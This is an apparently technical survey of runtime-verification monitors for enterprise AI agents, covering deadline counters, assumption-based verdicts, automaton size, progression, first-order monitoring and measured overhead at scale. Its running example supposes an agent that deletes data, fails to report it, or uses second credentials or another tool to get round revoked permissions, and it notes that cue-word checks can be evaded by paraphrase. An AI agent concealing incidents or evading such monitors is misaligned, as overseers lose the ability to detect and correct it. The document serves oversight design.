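*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) proposes a monitor for company agents that keeps a watchdog counter for each requirement. The monitor evaluates every requirement after each event. If a requirement is violated, the monitor pauses the agent, rolls back its action or escalates to a person. If the verdict is inconclusive, the monitor adds one to that requirement's counter.

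Their example requires the agent to eventually file a report on every transaction over $10,000. They call this a safety property, but under Alpern and Schneider's definition it is a liveness property, because the agent can always file later. With three-valued verdicts, the monitor would never find it violated, so only the algorithm's counter would register a missing report. The algorithm sets no limit at which the counter triggers anything.

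A second problem is that the counter goes up with every event, even when no report is due. It would read 8 at the end of the disk-cleanup session and also after an eight-step session without any incident, so its value gives no information about reports.

The counter becomes useful if it increases only while the four-valued verdict is "currently violated" and returns to zero when the agent reports. It then reads 1, 2 and 3 at steps 3 to 5, 0 at step 6, and 1 and 2 at steps 7 and 8. If an alarm goes off when the counter reaches k + 1, it goes off exactly when the agent breaks the k-step deadline. So a watchdog counter with a limit is a deadline monitor, and its designer has to justify the limit just as they would justify a deadline.

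### When a good average hides the serious cases

Judging a time limit by the share of reports that meet it can mislead operators, as Lanotte shows with a simulated hospital monitor. In at least 90% of cases, staff must document an intervention within a set time after an alarm for low blood oxygen. An AI component proposes widening the window from [1,3] to [1,8] time units after the alarm, and a separate statistical test then determines whether the change is accepted.

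The simulation contains 30,000 alarms. About a tenth belong to a protected group, the critical alarms that the hospital's protocol singles out. Staff respond within the wider window with probability 0.60 for protected alarms and 0.99 for the rest. The expected overall rate is

0.1 × 0.60 + 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.951.

In the run itself, the overall rate was 0.953 and the rate within the protected group was 0.608. A test of the overall rate alone accepted the wider window after 3,321 completed alarms, although staff missed about four in ten critical alarms. A test that also required 90% within the protected group never accepted the change. By the same arithmetic, the protected group, a tenth of alarms, accounts for roughly 1,200 of the 1,470 expected misses.

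Lanotte chose the probabilities rather than taking them from patient data, so the study doesn't show how often this happens in hospitals. But the same arithmetic applies in any setting, so an agent that promptly reports every misplaced file but never reports lost customer records could have an excellent average.

Serious incidents are rare, so testing them separately requires a large total number of cases. With the statistical bound in Lanotte's experiments, the protected group needs 928 responses without failure before the test can confirm a 90% rate. If protected cases make up 1% of the total, that takes about 92,800 cases on average. Few operators will see that many incidents, so reviewing every serious one by hand may be more sensible.

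Lanotte also specifies that if a limit changes while an obligation is open, the obligation keeps the window that was in force when it arose. Extending an agent's reporting limit on Tuesday therefore does not excuse a report that was already late on Monday.

### Assumptions about the system

Sometimes it is clear before a session ends that no report can come. In the booking process of De Giacomo and colleagues, for example, one rule requires that a customer who pays eventually gets a ticket, and another forbids any booking from including both a ticket and a cancellation. If a customer pays and then cancels, each rule can still be satisfied on its own, but no continuation satisfies both. A monitor that checks the two rules together can declare a permanent violation at once.

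In that case one requirement blocks another. Facts about the system can have the same effect. Assumption-based runtime verification, which Chun Tian developed in a thesis under Alessandro Cimatti and Stefano Tonetta, builds the monitor from the requirement and a model of the system. The monitor then considers only the futures that the model allows. Tian uses four verdicts:

- satisfied under the assumption, if every continuation that the model allows satisfies the requirement;
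- violated under the assumption, if every continuation that the model allows violates it;
- undecided, if the model allows continuations of both kinds;
- out of model, if the model does not allow the trace seen so far.

Suppose the company's platform permanently withdraws the agent's permission to send messages as soon as audit logs disappear. The model contains the rule G(revoked → G ¬report), and both "revoked" and "incident" hold at step 7. The model allows no continuation with another report, so the monitor flags a violation at step 7, while the agent is still running. If the platform instead removes the agent's write access after step 6, and the model has a rule that an agent without write access cannot cause an incident, the requirement is satisfied under the assumption.

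The same method helps with gaps in the labels. When the monitor cannot tell which of several traces occurred, it gives a final verdict only if all of them lead to the same one. In the example, the labeller may be unsure whether the message at step 6 counts as a report. With the model above, this does not change the verdict, because the loss of the audit logs stays unreported either way.

Assumptions can also let a monitor reach a verdict before the deadline. *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (2024) models the system with timed automata (automata with clocks) and finds in experiments that assumptions can lead to earlier verdicts. In the timed version of the example, suppose a restore takes at least 35 minutes and the agent cannot send messages until it finishes. If the restore starts at minute 6, no report can come before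 minute 41, but the 30-minute window closes at minute 34. The monitor can declare the violation at minute 6, so the overseer can learn of it 28 minutes sooner than if the monitor waited for the deadline.

Tian shows that monitoring under assumptions is in general as hard as model checking, so the monitor may no longer be lightweight. Somebody also has to supply the model, and it is easy to assume too much. Tian observes that a requirement without final verdicts always has some assumption that produces one, but that assumption may simply guarantee the requirement. For example, if the model includes the rule that the agent reports every incident within two steps, "report after every incident" is satisfied under the assumption before the session begins. When the trace breaks the rule at step 5, the verdict changes to "out of model", so the operator has built a deadline monitor that reports missed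 deadlines under a misleading name.

### What the verdict is worth if the model is wrong

A verdict that relies on an assumption depends on the model being correct. Suppose the agent has lost its messaging permission but finds it can still email the overseer through a customer-support tool. It sends the email at step 8 instead of closing the ticket. The monitor, which declared a violation at step 7, must now switch to "out of model". The earlier verdict was wrong, but the mistake is at least visible in the trace.

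Other mistakes do not show up in the trace. If the messaging service is down but the model lists it as working, the monitor stays undecided because the report it needs cannot arrive. A wrong "satisfied" verdict is worse. Suppose the platform removes the agent's write access, but the agent can still delete files with a second set of credentials. A later deletion puts the trace out of model only if the labeller recognises it as an incident and the monitor is still running, so an operator who switches monitors off after a final verdict would miss it.

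The best facts to include in the model are rules that the platform enforces, such as permissions and network access, because the operator can test them without understanding the language model. A model learned from the agent's past behaviour is less reliable. An agent that has never reported after a failed restore might still do so tomorrow, and if the monitor's model rules that out, the overseer could give up on a report that a single reminder would have produced.

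## How a monitor automaton is built and what it costs in theory

The two-state DFA for "report after every incident" is easy to draw by hand. An operator with thirty requirements, some with nested conditions, needs a program that turns formulas into monitors, and that program can run out of memory while building them, before the agent even starts. The size of a monitor depends less on the length of the formula than on how much of the past the monitor must record.

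### From a formula to a monitor

The standard construction for three-valued verdicts comes from Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, and Leucker (2025), in *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems*, sets it out again. It starts from Büchi automata, which are finite-state machines that read infinite traces. A Büchi automaton may have several possible next states for the same step, or none, so one trace can lead it along many paths. It accepts a trace if at least one path visits an accepting state infinitely often. (An automaton for finite traces only has to end in an accepting state, but an infinite trace has no end.)

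1. Build a Büchi automaton that accepts exactly the traces that satisfy the requirement, and a second one that accepts exactly the traces that violate it.
2. Mark every state from which the automaton can still accept some trace. A state qualifies if a path leads from it to an accepting state that lies on a loop.
3. Treat both machines as automata on finite traces, with the marked states as their accepting states. The first then accepts every prefix that is not bad, and the second accepts every prefix that is not good.
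4. Make both deterministic. Each state of the new automaton is the set of states that the old one could have reached on the same prefix.
5. Run the two DFAs side by side. The verdict is "violated for good" if the first rejects, "satisfied for good" if the second rejects, and "undecided" if both accept.
6. Merge all states that give the same verdict now and on every continuation.

The result is a Moore machine, which is a DFA with an output attached to each state.

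For the one-off report requirement, F report, the first automaton has a state "waiting" and an accepting state "reported". The second has a single accepting state, "silent", and no move for a step that contains a report. All three states are marked. Before any report, both automata accept the prefix, so the verdict is "undecided". When a report occurs, the second automaton has no move and rejects, so the verdict becomes "satisfied for good". The finished monitor has two states.

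The construction works less well for "report after every incident". The first automaton has the familiar two states, and "nothing owed" is the accepting one. The second must accept traces in which some incident is never followed by a report. It has a state "looking", where it can stay after any step. At an incident without a report, it can also move to an accepting state "silent", which has no move for a step with a report. All four states get a mark.

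| Situation | First automaton | Second automaton | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No open incident | nothing owed | looking | undecided |
| Open incident | report owed | looking or silent | undecided |

Both rows always give the same verdict, so step 6 merges them into one state whose verdict is always "undecided". After this minimisation, the monitor no longer distinguishes the two rows, and that distinction is the one piece of information an overseer would want.

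The LTLf automaton for the same formula has the same two states. Winkler and colleagues describe how to read the four verdicts off such a DFA. An accepting state means "permanently satisfied" if only accepting states are reachable from it, and "currently satisfied" otherwise. A non-accepting state means "permanently violated" if no accepting state is reachable from it, and "currently violated" otherwise. Here one state outputs "currently satisfied" and the other "currently violated", so they cannot be merged.

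One-state monitors are common. The 44% of benchmark formulas that Mascle and colleagues list as not monitorable are exactly those whose monitor has a single state. A formula can also be non-monitorable when its monitor has more than one state. *Runtime Verification* classifies X p ∨ G F p as not monitorable, although its monitor has four states. If p stands for "report", this formula requires a report at step 2 or infinitely many reports. If there is no report at step 2, the monitor ends up in a state where it outputs "undecided" forever.

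### Where the two exponentials come from

Step 1 can produce an automaton exponentially larger than the formula, and step 4 can make it exponentially larger again. Step 5 only multiplies the sizes of two DFAs. Leucker therefore gives a single-exponential bound on the size of the Büchi automaton and a double-exponential bound on the size of the monitor. Mascle and colleagues note that the double-exponential bound is tight, so no construction can avoid it for every formula.

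A requirement about ticket numbers shows both jumps. Suppose every incident has an n-bit ticket number, with one proposition per bit, and the agent occasionally sends an audit message naming one ticket number. The requirement is that at least one audit message names an incident that has occurred since the previous audit message. The formula compares the two numbers bit by bit, so its length grows in proportion to n.

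A Büchi automaton can pick out one incident, store its number and wait for the next audit message. This takes about 2ⁿ states, which is the first exponential. A deterministic monitor reads the incidents before the message that names one of them, so it has to store the whole set of numbers seen since the last audit message. Each set needs its own state because, for any two different sets, some audit message would satisfy the requirement after one but not the other.

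| Bits | Possible incident numbers | States of the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 17 |
| 3 | 8 | 257 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,537 |
| 5 | 32 | 4,294,967,297 |

The formula for five bits still fits on a few lines. A programmer who wrote this monitor by hand would store the current set in 32 bits, without listing the four billion possible states. The construction takes so much time and memory because it lists every state in advance, whether or not a session will reach it.

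Diekert and colleagues prove that, for a monitorable requirement, a Büchi automaton with n states always yields a monitor with at most 2ⁿ states, without a second automaton for the negation. Their construction tracks sets of states as in step 4 and merges all sets that accept every continuation into "satisfied for good". This avoids the product in step 5, but the bound is still doubly exponential in the size of the formula because, as they note, a formula can be exponentially smaller than any Büchi automaton for it. *Determinizing Monitors for HML with Recursion* (2016) shows an exponential gap between nondeterministic and deterministic monitors for a different logic, so the growth from making a monitor deterministic isn't peculiar to LTL.

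Leucker calls the minimised monitors optimal in size, which is true among monitors that give every final verdict as soon as it is certain. A monitor that may miss some verdicts can be far smaller. In an example adapted from Diekert and colleagues, an agent must take n steps without a deletion, delete something at step n + 1, and never delete in two consecutive steps. The full monitor has n + 4 states. A three-state monitor that detects only two deletions in a row still meets the formal definition of a monitor, because such a pair always remains possible. With n = 20, it would not report the violation when an agent deletes a folder at step 5.

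### One large automaton or ten small ones

The deadline version needs k + 2 states if one report settles all open incidents. The monitor then has to track only the oldest open incident, since its deadline comes first. For k = 3, the states are "nothing owed", "three steps left", "two steps left", "one step left" and "violated".

Now suppose a company distinguishes ten kinds of incident, such as data loss and leaked passwords, each with its own report and a limit of three steps. Several kinds can occur in the same step. A single automaton for all ten requirements needs a state for every combination of the four live states, which makes

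4¹⁰ = 1,048,576

live states, plus one for "violated". Minimisation can't reduce this number. Any two live states differ in the time left for at least one kind of incident, and if the agent reports everything except that kind, one of them leads to a violation sooner than the other. There are 20 propositions, so a full table of moves, with a row for each state and a column for each combination of propositions, would have about 1.1 trillion entries.

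Ten separate monitors have 50 states and 200 table entries in total. They miss no violation that a single joint monitor would catch, because the ten requirements share no propositions and the joint requirement fails exactly when one of the ten does. Together they still pass through the same million combinations of states, but no table has to list them.

### Requirements that cannot be split

Separate monitors fail when one requirement can block another. Suppose that closing the ticket at step 8 of the example also closes the agent's messaging channel, and a second requirement, G(closed → G ¬report), forbids reports from then on. The agent has not yet reported the loss of the audit logs, so it can still satisfy either requirement, but not both.

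| Monitor | States | Three-valued verdict after step 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Report after every incident | 1 | undecided |
| No report once the channel has closed | 3 | undecided |
| Both requirements together | 4 | violated for good |

The separate monitors will never raise an alarm if the agent stays silent. Combining the two minimised monitors cannot produce the joint monitor, because the first has only one state and does not track the open obligation. The LTLf automata do track it. Their product has 2 × 3 = 6 state combinations, and merging the three that represent a permanent violation into one leaves four states.

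With a deadline, using separate monitors delays the verdict but does not change it. If the channel closes right after an incident, one of the monitors will still raise an alarm within k steps, either because the deadline passes or because the agent sends a report after the channel closes. The same holds for any two safety requirements. If no continuation satisfies both, every continuation violates at least one, and that violation becomes certain after finitely many steps. Liveness requirements have no such guarantee, so they are the ones to check jointly.

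Two requirements can conflict only if they share a proposition, directly or through a chain of other requirements. An operator can therefore sort a long list into groups and build one automaton per group. However, propositions such as "end" or "closed" tend to appear in many requirements, and just one of them can put the whole list in one group.

### Progression: one state at a time

Progression avoids the automaton altogether. Its rewriting rules are:

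| Formula before the step | Formula after the step |
|---|---|
| report | true if the step contains a report, otherwise false |
| X p | p |
| F p | (result for p) ∨ F p |
| G p | (result for p) ∧ G p |
| p U q | (result for q) ∨ ((result for p) ∧ p U q) |

"And" and "or" carry over part by part, and a negated proposition gives the opposite truth value. Take the deadline version with k = 2, and call the whole formula φ:

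φ = G(incident → (report ∨ X report ∨ XX report))

- Steps 1 and 2 contain no incident, so φ stays as it is.
- Step 3 contains an incident and no report. The three options become false, report and X report, which leaves (report ∨ X report) ∧ φ.
- Step 4 leaves report ∧ φ.
- Step 5 contains no report, so the formula becomes false and the violation is final.

At each step, the monitor builds only the state it moves to. An eight-step session under the ten requirements above reaches at most nine of the million states, including the initial one.

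The formula can grow, though, because the rule for U keeps the original formula and adds rewritten copies of its parts. A single step can double the length, and Winkler and colleagues give a worst case proportional to |φ| · 2ᵗ after t steps, where |φ| is the length of the original formula. Without simplification, three unreported incidents in a row turn "report after every incident" into F report ∧ F report ∧ F report ∧ φ, and a thousand incidents add a thousand copies of F report. Deleting duplicates leaves one. With suitable simplification, the number of different formulas that can arise is at most doubly exponential in |φ|, because each corresponds to a state of the DFA. Formulas then repeat in long sessions, so a program can reuse earlier results.

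Progression must also determine whether a violation is permanent, which isn't always clear from the rewritten formula. For example, the conjuncts F report and G ¬report contradict each other, though neither is false by itself. After each step, the monitor therefore checks whether any continuation satisfies the remaining formula or, if the trace so far satisfies the requirement, whether any continuation violates it. Some formulas need only one of these checks. If the deadline version uses the lenient X, which treats a missing next step as true, every violation is permanent as soon as it occurs, so "currently violated" never arises and the monitor can skip the check for it.

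*From propositional to first-order monitoring* (Bauer, Küster and Vegliach, 2013) gives the complexity of these checks. Checking whether a finished trace satisfies an LTL formula takes time proportional to the length of the trace times the length of the formula. Deciding whether a prefix is good or bad is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable with memory polynomial in the size of the input. All known algorithms for PSPACE-complete problems take exponential time in the worst case. Recognising bad prefixes is this hard because a program that does it can also decide whether an LTL formula is satisfiable, which is known to be PSPACE-complete. A formula φ has no satisfying trace exactly when a single arbitrary step is a bad prefix for X φ.

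Building an automaton takes computation before the session starts, but each step then needs only one table lookup, while progression does a little computation at every step. Winkler and colleagues combine the two by starting to monitor with progression while another thread builds the DFA, then switching over if the DFA is ever finished.

### Incidents with identities

None of the formulas so far matches reports with incidents, because a proposition such as "report" has no room for the name of a folder. First-order temporal logic adds names. The requirement becomes

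G ∀x : incident. F report(x)

which says that for every x named by an incident at some step, a report about x follows at that step or later. In the example session, the trace would contain incident(customers) at step 3, report(customers) at step 6 and incident(audit) at step 7. If the agent had deleted both folders before step 6 and mentioned only the customer records, the obligation for the audit logs would stay open.

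Bauer, Küster and Vegliach monitor such formulas with a spawning automaton. It works like a Büchi automaton, except that it starts a child automaton for each name the quantifier binds in the current step. The deletion at step 3 starts a child that waits for report(customers). That child finishes at step 6, and the monitor discards it. Step 7 starts another child, for the audit logs, and it is still waiting when the session ends. The overall three-valued verdict remains "undecided", but an overseer can see from the waiting children what the agent still has to report, which is more useful.

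The monitor's memory grows with the number of open obligations. Bauer and colleagues wrote their logic for monitoring Android apps, and one of their rules forbids text messages to numbers outside the user's contacts. A monitor can check that rule immediately and discard the number. If a rule requires incidents to be reported later, the monitor must store each name until the report comes. Bauer and colleagues point out that for some formulas no method can avoid this growth. For the reporting rule, this follows from a counting argument. After n incidents with different names, any subset of them may still be open, and a monitor that gives the verdicts "currently satisfied" and "currently violated" correctly has to distinguish all 2ⁿ subsets, which takes at least n bits. If the reports have a deadline, the monitor must also store when each incident happened.

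So the agents that report least use the most memory, and a runaway agent that deletes a million files without reporting them could exhaust that memory. A sensible operator would cap the list and raise an alarm if it overflows.

Final verdicts also become harder to reach. Whether a prefix is good or bad is undecidable in this logic, meaning that no algorithm can answer correctly in every case. This is because formulas may call arbitrary programs, such as a lookup in the contact list, and no algorithm can determine in general whether a program returns "yes" for at least one input. Bauer and colleagues' monitor is therefore sound but incomplete. Its final verdicts are always correct, but it may stay at "undecided" after the outcome is certain.

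They also compared the spawning automaton's size with that of progression on random traces of 100 steps. For one formula, progression kept adding redundant copies of a conjunct, while the automaton stayed roughly the same size. For a formula that required stored names, both grew.

### Arithmetic

Names let a monitor tell incidents apart, but some requirements also compare numbers from one step to the next. Winkler and colleagues give an example where a value x must rise at every step and must equal 2 at some step. If x jumps from 0 to 3, the requirement is permanently violated, because x would have to fall to reach 2. An ordinary DFA returns "currently violated", because it treats "x has risen" and "x equals 2" as unrelated propositions, so the second could still become true later.

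A correct monitor has to reason about the numbers, which is also undecidable for unrestricted arithmetic. A few whole-number variables that go up and down are enough to simulate any computer program, and no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program ever stops.

Winkler and colleagues prove that progression always terminates when constraints only compare rational variables with each other or with constants. They prove the same for whole-number constraints limited to comparisons with constants, equality between variables and conditions on remainders. Progression also terminates for some formulas that contain a sum. In a co-safety requirement, the sum can appear in the condition that ends the wait, as in "x stays below y until the next step brings x + y to 27". In a safety requirement, it can appear in the condition that has to hold step after step, as in "the next x equals x + y at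 every step up to and including the first at which x is divisible by 3".

A time limit on reports falls just outside the first kind if someone writes it as "report time minus incident time is at most 30", because the formula uses subtraction. It falls inside if the labeller calculates the minutes since the oldest open incident and the formula only compares that number with 30. The monitor can then predict less, because it no longer has the rule for how the number grows.

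### Several agents at once

When agents work in parallel, the order of entries in a log can be arbitrary. Suppose the cleanup agent deletes a folder while a second agent messages the overseer about a different server, and the labeller counts the message as a report. Neither step affects the other, so the log could have recorded them in either order. But the requirement "report after every incident" holds if the log lists the deletion first and fails otherwise.

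Leucker addresses this by writing the requirement in LTrL, a version of LTL that describes which steps depend on which, so that every possible order of the steps gets the same verdict. The monitor is built in almost the same way, but the automata are much larger. Their size is non-elementary, meaning that no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds it, and the height needed grows as "until" operators nest more deeply. Leucker has not yet implemented the method.

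The reporting duty probably doesn't need it. A genuine report of a deletion depends on the deletion and can only come after it. If the operator declares incidents and reports dependent on each other, G(incident → F report) has the same truth value for every order the log could have had. Ordinary LTL is then enough, and its two exponentials are modest by comparison. Leucker mentions the alternative of testing whether an LTL formula is independent of accidental order and then using the usual construction, and credits it to an anonymous reviewer.

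### Checking monitorability in advance

Checking whether a requirement is monitorable before building its monitor automaton could save hours, but this problem is PSPACE-complete for requirements given as Büchi automata. Diekert and colleagues sketch a procedure that, for every set of states the Büchi automaton can reach, looks for a path to a set that accepts either everything or nothing.

The complexity of this problem is unsettled for LTL formulas. *Monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2010) claims that it is PSPACE-complete for them as well, but the argument appears to rely on testing in PSPACE whether a formula is a liveness requirement. Diekert and colleagues report that Andreas Bauer told them in 2012 that the published proofs for that test were not convincing. They then proved that the test is EXPSPACE-complete, so it can require memory exponential in the length of the formula.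 Orna Kupferman and Gal Vardi independently proved the same result.

This removes the support for the 2010 claim but does not refute it, since monitorability could still be easier to test than liveness. Diekert and colleagues proved only that testing an LTL formula for monitorability is PSPACE-hard and can be done in exponential memory, and they explain that their proof for liveness does not establish anything more about monitorability. *Runtime Verification*, from 2026, gives the same two bounds and cites only their 2015 paper for them.

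The gap matters little in practice to anyone who builds the automaton anyway, because a search of the finished graph shows whether every reachable state still has a path to a final verdict. *Runtime Verification* extends this to monitors that see only some of the propositions and use a model of the system, where searching a finite graph also answers the question.

Diekert and colleagues also prove that if a requirement has a monitor with n states in their sense, one fixed sequence of at most (n − 1)² steps forces a final verdict, whatever happened before it. For the deadline version with k = 3, an incident followed by three silent steps is such a sequence. An operator can replay it in a test session to check that the alarm goes off. No such sequence exists for "report after every incident".

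## Measured speed, memory and scale of monitors

The doubly exponential bound applies to the worst formulas, which few operators will write. In September 2026 Winkler and colleagues published a comparison of how monitors perform on large formulas in practice. They tested automata, progression, and the two in parallel on the same formulas and traces.

### Automata against progression

For part of their tests, Winkler and colleagues took business event logs from the website of the IEEE Task Force on Process Mining and used the program Declare4Py to find rules that the traces in each log follow. They joined all the rules from a log into one long formula and monitored it on up to 100 random traces from the same log, which gave 3,637 pairs of formula and trace. The formulas have an average size of 2,000 (roughly a count of symbols) but only about seven propositions, and the average trace has 18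 steps.

The rest comes from a 2025 competition for programs that turn formulas into controllers. Those 1,744 formulas are larger, with an average size of 5,000 and about 50 propositions. For each formula, the team generated up to three traces of 500 steps: one random, one that follows a path through the automaton, and one that meets whatever progression still requires at each step. This produced 4,471 pairs of formulas and traces.

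Every run had a limit of 180 seconds on a computer with a 10-core Intel Core i7-1365U processor and 32 GB of memory. All methods gave the same verdicts. These are the results for the business-process set, where Lydia and Spot are two programs that build automata:

| Method | Pairs finished (of 3,637) | Median time | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automata built with Lydia | 2,621 | 0.09 s | 0.80 s |
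| Automata built with Spot | 2,621 | 0.01 s | 2.11 s |
| Progression | 3,535 | 0.19 s | 2.71 s |
| Automata (Spot) and progression in parallel | 3,577 | 0.11 s | 4.42 s |

The times cover only the runs that finished, so a method that solves more of the hard pairs looks slower on average. Once built, an automaton monitors faster than progression does. On the competition pairs that both methods finished, progression took about twice as long. But building the automata took more than 90% of their total time and caused almost all their timeouts. Progression spent 62% of its time checking whether some continuation could still satisfy or violate the formula.

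On the competition set, the two methods failed on different formulas. Progression finished 3,710 pairs and Lydia's automata about 3,500, but they had only 2,744 pairs in common. The published overlaps imply that the parallel monitor, which runs both methods, finished at least 4,420 of the 4,471 pairs. Over both sets, progression finished 18% more pairs than automata, and the parallel monitor about 30% more.

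Whenever progression timed out and the automaton did not, the final verdict was permanent. Winkler and colleagues suspect that the satisfiability checker causes these timeouts, because it finds a continuation more easily than it proves that none exists. The monitor for "Report after every incident" does not have this problem, because that requirement never gets a permanent verdict while a session is running.

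Progression has a much larger advantage on requirements with arithmetic. Of 36 pairs collected from the literature, progression finished 32, automata finished 19, and ada, an older automata tool, finished 10. Where both progression and automata succeeded, progression took on average 28% of the time automata took, and more than 99% of the automata's time went into building them. The 36 pairs come from only 18 cases, each run once with whole numbers and once with real numbers. The type of number can greatly affect speed. Progression monitored one rule about emissions in 0.09 seconds with whole numbers and 28.6 seconds with real numbers.

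### What the benchmarks imply for a short policy

One of the rule patterns in the business set is G(a → X F b). With "incident" for a and "report" for b, this is the running example, the duty to report after every incident, except that a report in the same step does not count. The benchmark puts this rule in a conjunction with many others about the same few propositions. Such rules are hard to separate into groups, which is why the automata grow so large.

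On the competition set, progression had a clear advantage on formulas above a size of about 1,000 or with more than about 80 propositions, while automata were often faster on smaller ones. An operator's policy is likely to be much shorter than that. Thirty requirements of size ten have a total size of 300, even if the operator joins them all into one formula. An automaton should therefore suit a short policy without arithmetic.

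The experiment also understates how useful automata would be to a company with many agents. Each pair had its own 180-second limit, whereas a company builds an automaton once and uses it for every session. Winkler and colleagues make the same point about specifications that are checked against many traces. An hour of construction would be reasonable if thousands of agents then used the automaton for a month.

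The pair counts are also weaker evidence about formulas in general than they seem. At 100 traces per log, the 3,637 pairs could come from as few as 37 different formulas, and the 1,016 pairs on which the automata failed could come from as few as 11. Another set of logs could easily shift the 72% success rate by ten percentage points.

The competition traces also differ from agent sessions. Once progression reaches a permanent verdict, the program repeats it for the remaining steps. This shortcut and the reuse of earlier results explain why progression needed only 61 satisfiability checks on average for a 500-step trace. A random trace probably breaks some rule early, but the monitor can't take that shortcut when an agent behaves well. The difference hardly matters for "report after every incident". Progression alternates between two formulas, one with an open obligation and one without, so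 two checks are enough for a session of any length.

### The cost of a check inside an agent framework

Winkler and colleagues timed monitors that read finished traces from memory. In a live agent, other software has to intercept each action, turn it into an event, pass it to the monitor and wait for the verdict. Two studies from October 2026 measured parts of this process.

Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, describes AgenticRV, a Python program that connects monitors to LangGraph, a framework for agent workflows, and to two protocols through which agents call tools and other agents. The timing tests ran on an Apple M3 Pro with 18 GiB of memory. For each condition, Ferrando started 20 fresh processes and measured five batches of about 200 milliseconds in each, after three batches to warm up. The monitors in these tests return an answer at once without checking anything,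 so the figures show the cost of the plumbing alone. A call to a guarded tool took the following times:

| Monitors attached | Mean time per tool call |
|---|---|
| 0 | 298 µs |
| 1 | 574 µs |
| 2 | 629 µs |
| 4 | 805 µs |
| 8 | 1,167 µs |

With AgenticRV, the first monitor adds 276 µs (millionths of a second) and each later one adds about 85 µs. Connecting the framework itself adds more time. A minimal LangGraph workflow took 223 µs alone, 919 µs with AgenticRV connected but no monitor, and 1,333 µs with one monitor.

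The size of an event also affects monitoring time. With 256 KiB of data attached to an event, passing only the header to the monitor took 134 µs longer than ignoring the event. Passing everything took 246 µs longer, and computing a hash of the data took 751 µs longer. A monitor for incident reports needs only a few yes-or-no labels, so it can use the header-only option once a labeller has read the data.

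In *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) timed monitors that check the tool calls of simulated agents. The agents plan medical evacuations, military supply convoys and the handling of personal data. Before each tool call takes effect, one monitor checks places and data destinations, another checks the order and timing of events, and a third looks for suspicious words in free text. The team replayed 65 tool calls from the evacuation missions 1,000 times each on an Apple M4 Pro with 24 GB of memory. All three checks together took 5.2 µs per event on average, and 99% of events took no more than 13.3 µs. The convoy missions gave almost the same result, and checks on the simpler data-handling agent took 2.0 µs. Another table gives 3.6 µs for the full set of checks, and the paper doesn't explain the difference,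 though both figures are only a few microseconds.

The gap between 5 µs and several hundred exists mostly because the studies timed different things. Kekatos and colleagues called their monitors directly within one Python process. Ferrando included the queues and records that carry an event from the framework to the monitor and back. Neither figure includes time for a language model or a network. The evacuation study checks free text against a fixed list of cue words, which takes almost no computation but can be evaded by paraphrasing.

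No requirement in either study concerns the future. Ferrando's temporal rule lets an agent apply a fix only if an approval came within the last six steps and a backup within the last three. Kekatos and colleagues require, for example, that command clear an aircraft before it launches. They acknowledge that their framework cannot express a liveness requirement such as "the casualty must reach a surgical facility".

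The two studies' timings are still useful for the reporting duty, because an overseer mostly needs the four-valued verdict, which depends only on the past. A past-time monitor can compute that verdict by checking for an incident with no report at that step or since. It can check a deadline by looking for an incident more than k steps old with no report since. Each event should take about as long to process as it did for the rules in the two studies, though neither study tested these checks.

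### Monitors that track names

Requirements that refer to individual items, such as "each deleted folder gets its own report", need a first-order monitor, and MonPoly and DejaVu are two established ones. Kekatos and colleagues ran both only to check the verdicts of their own Python monitor. On 18 exported evacuation traces with 32 time points in total, MonPoly found violations at the same six points as the Python monitor. DejaVu found five of the six. It missed a launch that came too late, because the version they used doesn't support time limits.

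A log of 32 time points tests agreement but does not measure throughput, the number of events a monitor can process per second. The 5.2 µs figure is for the team's own monitors, not MonPoly. For a first-order monitor of reports, the number of open incidents matters as well as the number of events, because the monitor has to match each report to its incident. Throughput measured on a log in which every incident is reported promptly would be a poor guide to throughput in a session with thousands of unreported incidents.

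### Thirty thousand agents

Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* reports figures from Anthropic that give a realistic scale for monitoring. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents worked on the company's main internal platform at any one time. The company screens every action before it happens. It counted more than a billion decisions that month and blocked one in 47,000. A billion decisions in 31 days is about 373 per second, or one per agent every 80 seconds.

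Suppose an operator gives each of these agents 100 two-state monitors. Each monitor needs one bit to record whether a report is owed:

30,000 × 100 × 1 bit = 3,000,000 bits = 375 kB.

Storing three million monitor states at one byte each takes 3 MB. Adding an eight-byte timestamp to each for the oldest open incident brings the total to 27 MB. The agents can share the transition tables, so they don't need separate copies.

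Processor time is also manageable. At 5.2 µs per event, 373 events per second use about 0.2% of one processor core. A hundred separate monitors in a system like AgenticRV would use far more processor time. Ferrando measured an increase of 85 µs per additional monitor, but only up to eight monitors. If that rate holds up to a hundred, every tool call takes an extra 8.7 milliseconds and the whole platform needs a little over three cores. An operator can avoid most of this overhead by registering one monitor that updates all hundred states.

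The labels are another matter. Suppose a language model reads every step to decide which propositions hold, uses 1,000 tokens per step for its instructions and the action, and costs $1 per million tokens. Suppose also that a core costs $1 per hour, which is deliberately high. Both prices are round numbers that make the sums easy to rescale. For a billion steps, the monthly costs are:

| Work | Core-hours | Cost |
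|---|---|---|
| Three checks as in the evacuation study, at 5.2 µs | 1.4 | about $1 |
| Writing a log, at 76 µs | 21 | $21 |
| 100 separately registered monitors, at 8.7 ms | 2,400 | $2,400 |
| Labels from a language model | | $1,000,000 |

Labelling costs about 400 times as much as running even the wasteful version of the monitors. The two would cost the same only if the price fell to about a quarter of a cent per million tokens. The figure of 1,000 tokens may also be too low. Whether "one folder restored" counts as a report depends on what happened earlier, so a careful labeller might reread the whole session at each step. In a session of n steps with t tokens each, this takes t × n(n + 1)/2 tokens. For 200 steps, that is about 100 times as many as reading each step once.

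The monitor's state can remove much of this work. A report doesn't change the state when none is owed, so the labeller only has to look for incidents and, if it finds one, check whether the same step reports it. Once a report is owed, the labeller only has to look for reports, because further incidents don't change the state. In the disk-cleanup session, a short program can rule out steps 1 and 2, which only read data, and steps 4, 5 and 8, which can't be reports because they contain no message to the overseer. The language model has to read only steps 3, 6 and 7.

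A monitor that tracks each folder by name can't make this saving, because the labeller never checks for incidents while an obligation is open. The short program can also be wrong, for instance about a script that looks harmless but deletes files.

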